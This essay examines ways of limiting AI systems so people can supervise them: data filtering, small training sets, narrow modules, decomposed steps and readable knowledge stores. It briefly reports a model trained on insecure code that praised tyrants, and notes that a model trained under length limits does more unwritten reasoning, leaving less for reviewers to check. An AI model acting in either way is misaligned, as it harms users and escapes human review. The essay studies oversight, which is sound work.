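Developers who want a model to be ignorant of a particular subject can remove documents about it before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with material related to biological weapons. They searched for telltale terms, used a classifier to select which of the matching documents to remove, and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on the remaining data. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

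O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for instance after a search tool had found it.

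This is strong evidence that developers can keep a chosen subject out of a model's weights. Limiting a model's knowledge to what one person knows would be much harder. To build a screening model that knew only what one medical reviewer knows, developers would have to filter out nearly everything else in its training text, including chess and Portuguese tax law. Filtering would also be a crude way to remove knowledge that could serve an unwanted goal, because a model trained without any descriptions of deception would have a poor understanding of people.

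The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that language researchers started in 2023, limits the amount of training text rather than its subject matter. In its main track, entrants may train a model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a twelve-year-old has encountered. Much of the text is transcribed speech, subtitles and children's books. Oh and Linzen propose training models of human reading on less text, which gives psychologists a reason to want such models.

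On tests of grammar and of understanding short texts, the winning entries in 2023 beat some models trained on far more text. Limiting the text reduced the models' knowledge much more than their grammar. In the 2024 round, the organisers' baseline models scored only slightly above chance on questions about how objects and people normally behave, which a twelve-year-old would find easy. A child learns that cups break by dropping one, but a model trained only on as many words as a child hears has no such experience. Training a model on a human amount of text can therefore leave it with much less than human knowledge, and none of these models could be trusted to judge a clinical trial.

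### Limiting the work in a call

Designers can also restrict what a model does in each call, whatever knowledge it has. One way is to use small modules, each trained for a single task, as Conjecture wanted.

The first of Co-LMLM's two annotators is a good example of such a module, although its makers were not trying to emulate anyone. It labels each token of a document as the beginning of a fact, the continuation of one, or neither. Because it never writes text, it can mark the wrong words but can't introduce a false statement. Feldman and colleagues separated this job from writing the questions partly because a model that reproduced the whole document might have altered it.

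A similar module in the iron review could highlight the sentence that describes how a trial assigned its patients. The reviewer would read that sentence and agree or disagree. But the module could only highlight sentences, so it couldn't warn her that the trial looked fraudulent. It may also draw on broad knowledge despite its narrow output, because developers usually make such modules by fine-tuning a general language model, and anything in the model's weights might affect which sentence it highlights.

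Limiting the length of an answer reduces the reasoning that can go into it, because the model makes fewer passes through its layers. But the model usually cuts its written reasons first. If developers also train the model under the limit, it will learn to do more work in each token, and the reviewer will have less to read about a judgement that is just as large. It is safer to ask a smaller question in each call and leave the model room to explain its answer.

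| Limit | Effect on what a step contains | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Small module for one task | Fewer kinds of output, and less knowledge if developers train it from scratch | Usually faster |
| Fewer layers | Less unseen reasoning per token | Faster |
| Shorter answers | Less reasoning, and fewer reasons to check | Faster |
| Fewer answers per hour | None | Slower |
| Smaller questions | Less work in each call | Slower, unless calls run side by side |

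Only the limit on answers per hour leaves the step itself unchanged.

### Ought's experiments with people

Splitting work into small questions assumes that people can judge the pieces. Ought tested this on people before language models were good enough to take part. In one series of experiments, programmers worked on a problem in relay. Each had ten minutes and could pass on only code and notes. If a programmer needs four minutes to read the notes, only six are left to add anything, so shorter turns increase the share of time spent catching up.

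*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a second experiment, which is closer to what a reviewer of AI steps would do. Ought wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the film review or the other steps, and judged whether it was sound. This exposed some false claims, because their arguments contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about the same step, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps.

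Those arguments required no superhuman knowledge or speed. The steps were short, and people had written them for other people. They were still hard to judge because their soundness depended on context the participants couldn't see. For example, praise for the lead actor supports the claim that a critic liked the film, unless the critic goes on to say that everything else was dreadful. A small step is therefore easy to check only if the reviewer also gets the context it depends on, which makes checking take longer.

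Ought had better results once models did the steps and researchers could study the failures. In *Iterated Decomposition*, researchers ran a program made of several model calls, looked for the call that had gone wrong, and divided or rewrote it. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo used in a trial, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about computer science papers. These gains were over simpler programs that ran on the models of the time, and a current model might do the whole job in one call. The work still shows that readable steps can help developers find errors as well as reassure a reviewer.

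Voyager, a system that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft, went further and kept its steps as ordinary code. GPT-4 wrote a short program for each new skill, and later programs could use earlier ones. Leahy and Alfour took it as a model for their own approach because it adds abilities as code that people can read before it runs, watch while it runs and trace afterwards. They also noticed that the collection became untidy, beginning with sensible skills such as crafting a chest and ending with one called "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Someone could understand every program in such a library and still have little idea what the programs could do together.

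Checking the steps also takes a lot of the reviewer's time. If the iron review covers 400 studies, with five steps for each, spending one minute on every step takes 33 hours. Checking a random 5% of the steps takes 100 minutes and would reveal a common fault, but probably not a rare one.

### What a lookup shows

A model with few facts in its weights needs a separate store of facts for most real work, and a large store makes the system's knowledge superhuman again. The largest store that Feldman and colleagues built has 2.2 billion entries. Someone who read one entry a second without stopping would need about 70 years. If a reasoning step has to stay within what one person could know, moving the facts from the weights to a store that large doesn't meet the requirement.

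A model's step is much easier to supervise when the model has to look up facts. If the model that recommended a brand of iron tablets had looked up the contaminated batch, the reviewer could see this in the record of its lookups and ask why the answer left it out. If a model has to look up the drug and the effect of stomach acid separately, both facts also appear in the text, where the reviewer can check the argument that connects them.

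Designers can also choose what goes in the store. They could limit the screening model's store to nutrition and clinical trials, which is far easier than narrowing its knowledge by filtering trillions of training tokens. They can correct an entry without retraining the model. In a standard test of forgetting, Feldman and colleagues deleted the relevant entries, and the model forgot the material without getting worse at anything else. Methods that alter the weights usually damage other abilities.

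These advantages depend on the weights not holding the same facts. In *Mixture-of-Memories*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) added new memories to ordinary models without changing the original weights. One is a readable store, and when the system finds a reliable match there, it copies the stored answer word for word. Otherwise the answer comes from the original weights and two added neural memories, which nobody can read. The combination raised a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model's average score on factual questions by 15.6%. This is useful for keeping a model up to date, but the model knows more than before, and a reviewer who sees no lookup can't conclude that it used no outside knowledge.

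Some kinds of knowledge can't easily go into a store. Co-LMLM's annotators mark the shortest stretch of text that answers a question, such as a name or a date. Knowledge of how to flatter someone, or of what a dishonest adviser sounds like, is spread over whole stories and stays in the weights. A model that praised tyrants after being trained on insecure code seems to have drawn on this second kind of knowledge. Even a perfect record of its lookups would probably not have shown that this was going to happen.

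### Whether restricted systems can compete

One commenter under the roadmap feared that Leahy would spend years building AI properly while somebody else rushed ahead with existing methods. The commenter also worried that talented people might follow him instead of working on the systems companies would actually build. Leahy replied that his plan was meant to keep AI below AGI, and that no technical work would help unless someone also stopped reckless developers. Conjecture had already conceded in July 2023 that its systems would be less powerful than superintelligence, and had said that this was its aim.

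The small models weaken the objection for some kinds of work. Co-LMLM answers hard factual questions about as well as much larger models that answer from memory, and HRM-Text does fairly well at mathematics for the price of a laptop. Screening abstracts, for example, doesn't require a model that can program for a week. A hospital might well prefer a cheap model that gives a source for every fact and whose errors staff can correct the same day.

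But unrestricted models can use a knowledge store too. Feldman and colleagues found that even Co-LMLM improved further with conventional document search, and anyone can add such a search to a model a thousand times its size. The restricted system is still cheaper and easier for people to check, but it loses to larger models wherever more ability is worth paying for. That includes the work that worries Leahy most, such as AI research, where the leading agents already finish tasks that take a person days and no restricted system comes close. Conjecture's closure is little evidence either way, because young companies fail for many reasons.

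Buyers might value checking more if they were legally responsible for what their systems did. Leahy and Alfour gave the example of a social network whose ranking code contained a line that made members of an ethnic minority less visible. A court could find that line and the person who wrote it, but when a neural network has the same effect, the company can blame the algorithm. If judges stopped accepting that excuse, a readable system would save its owner money in court, though a firm that earned enough from an unreadable one might just pay the damages.
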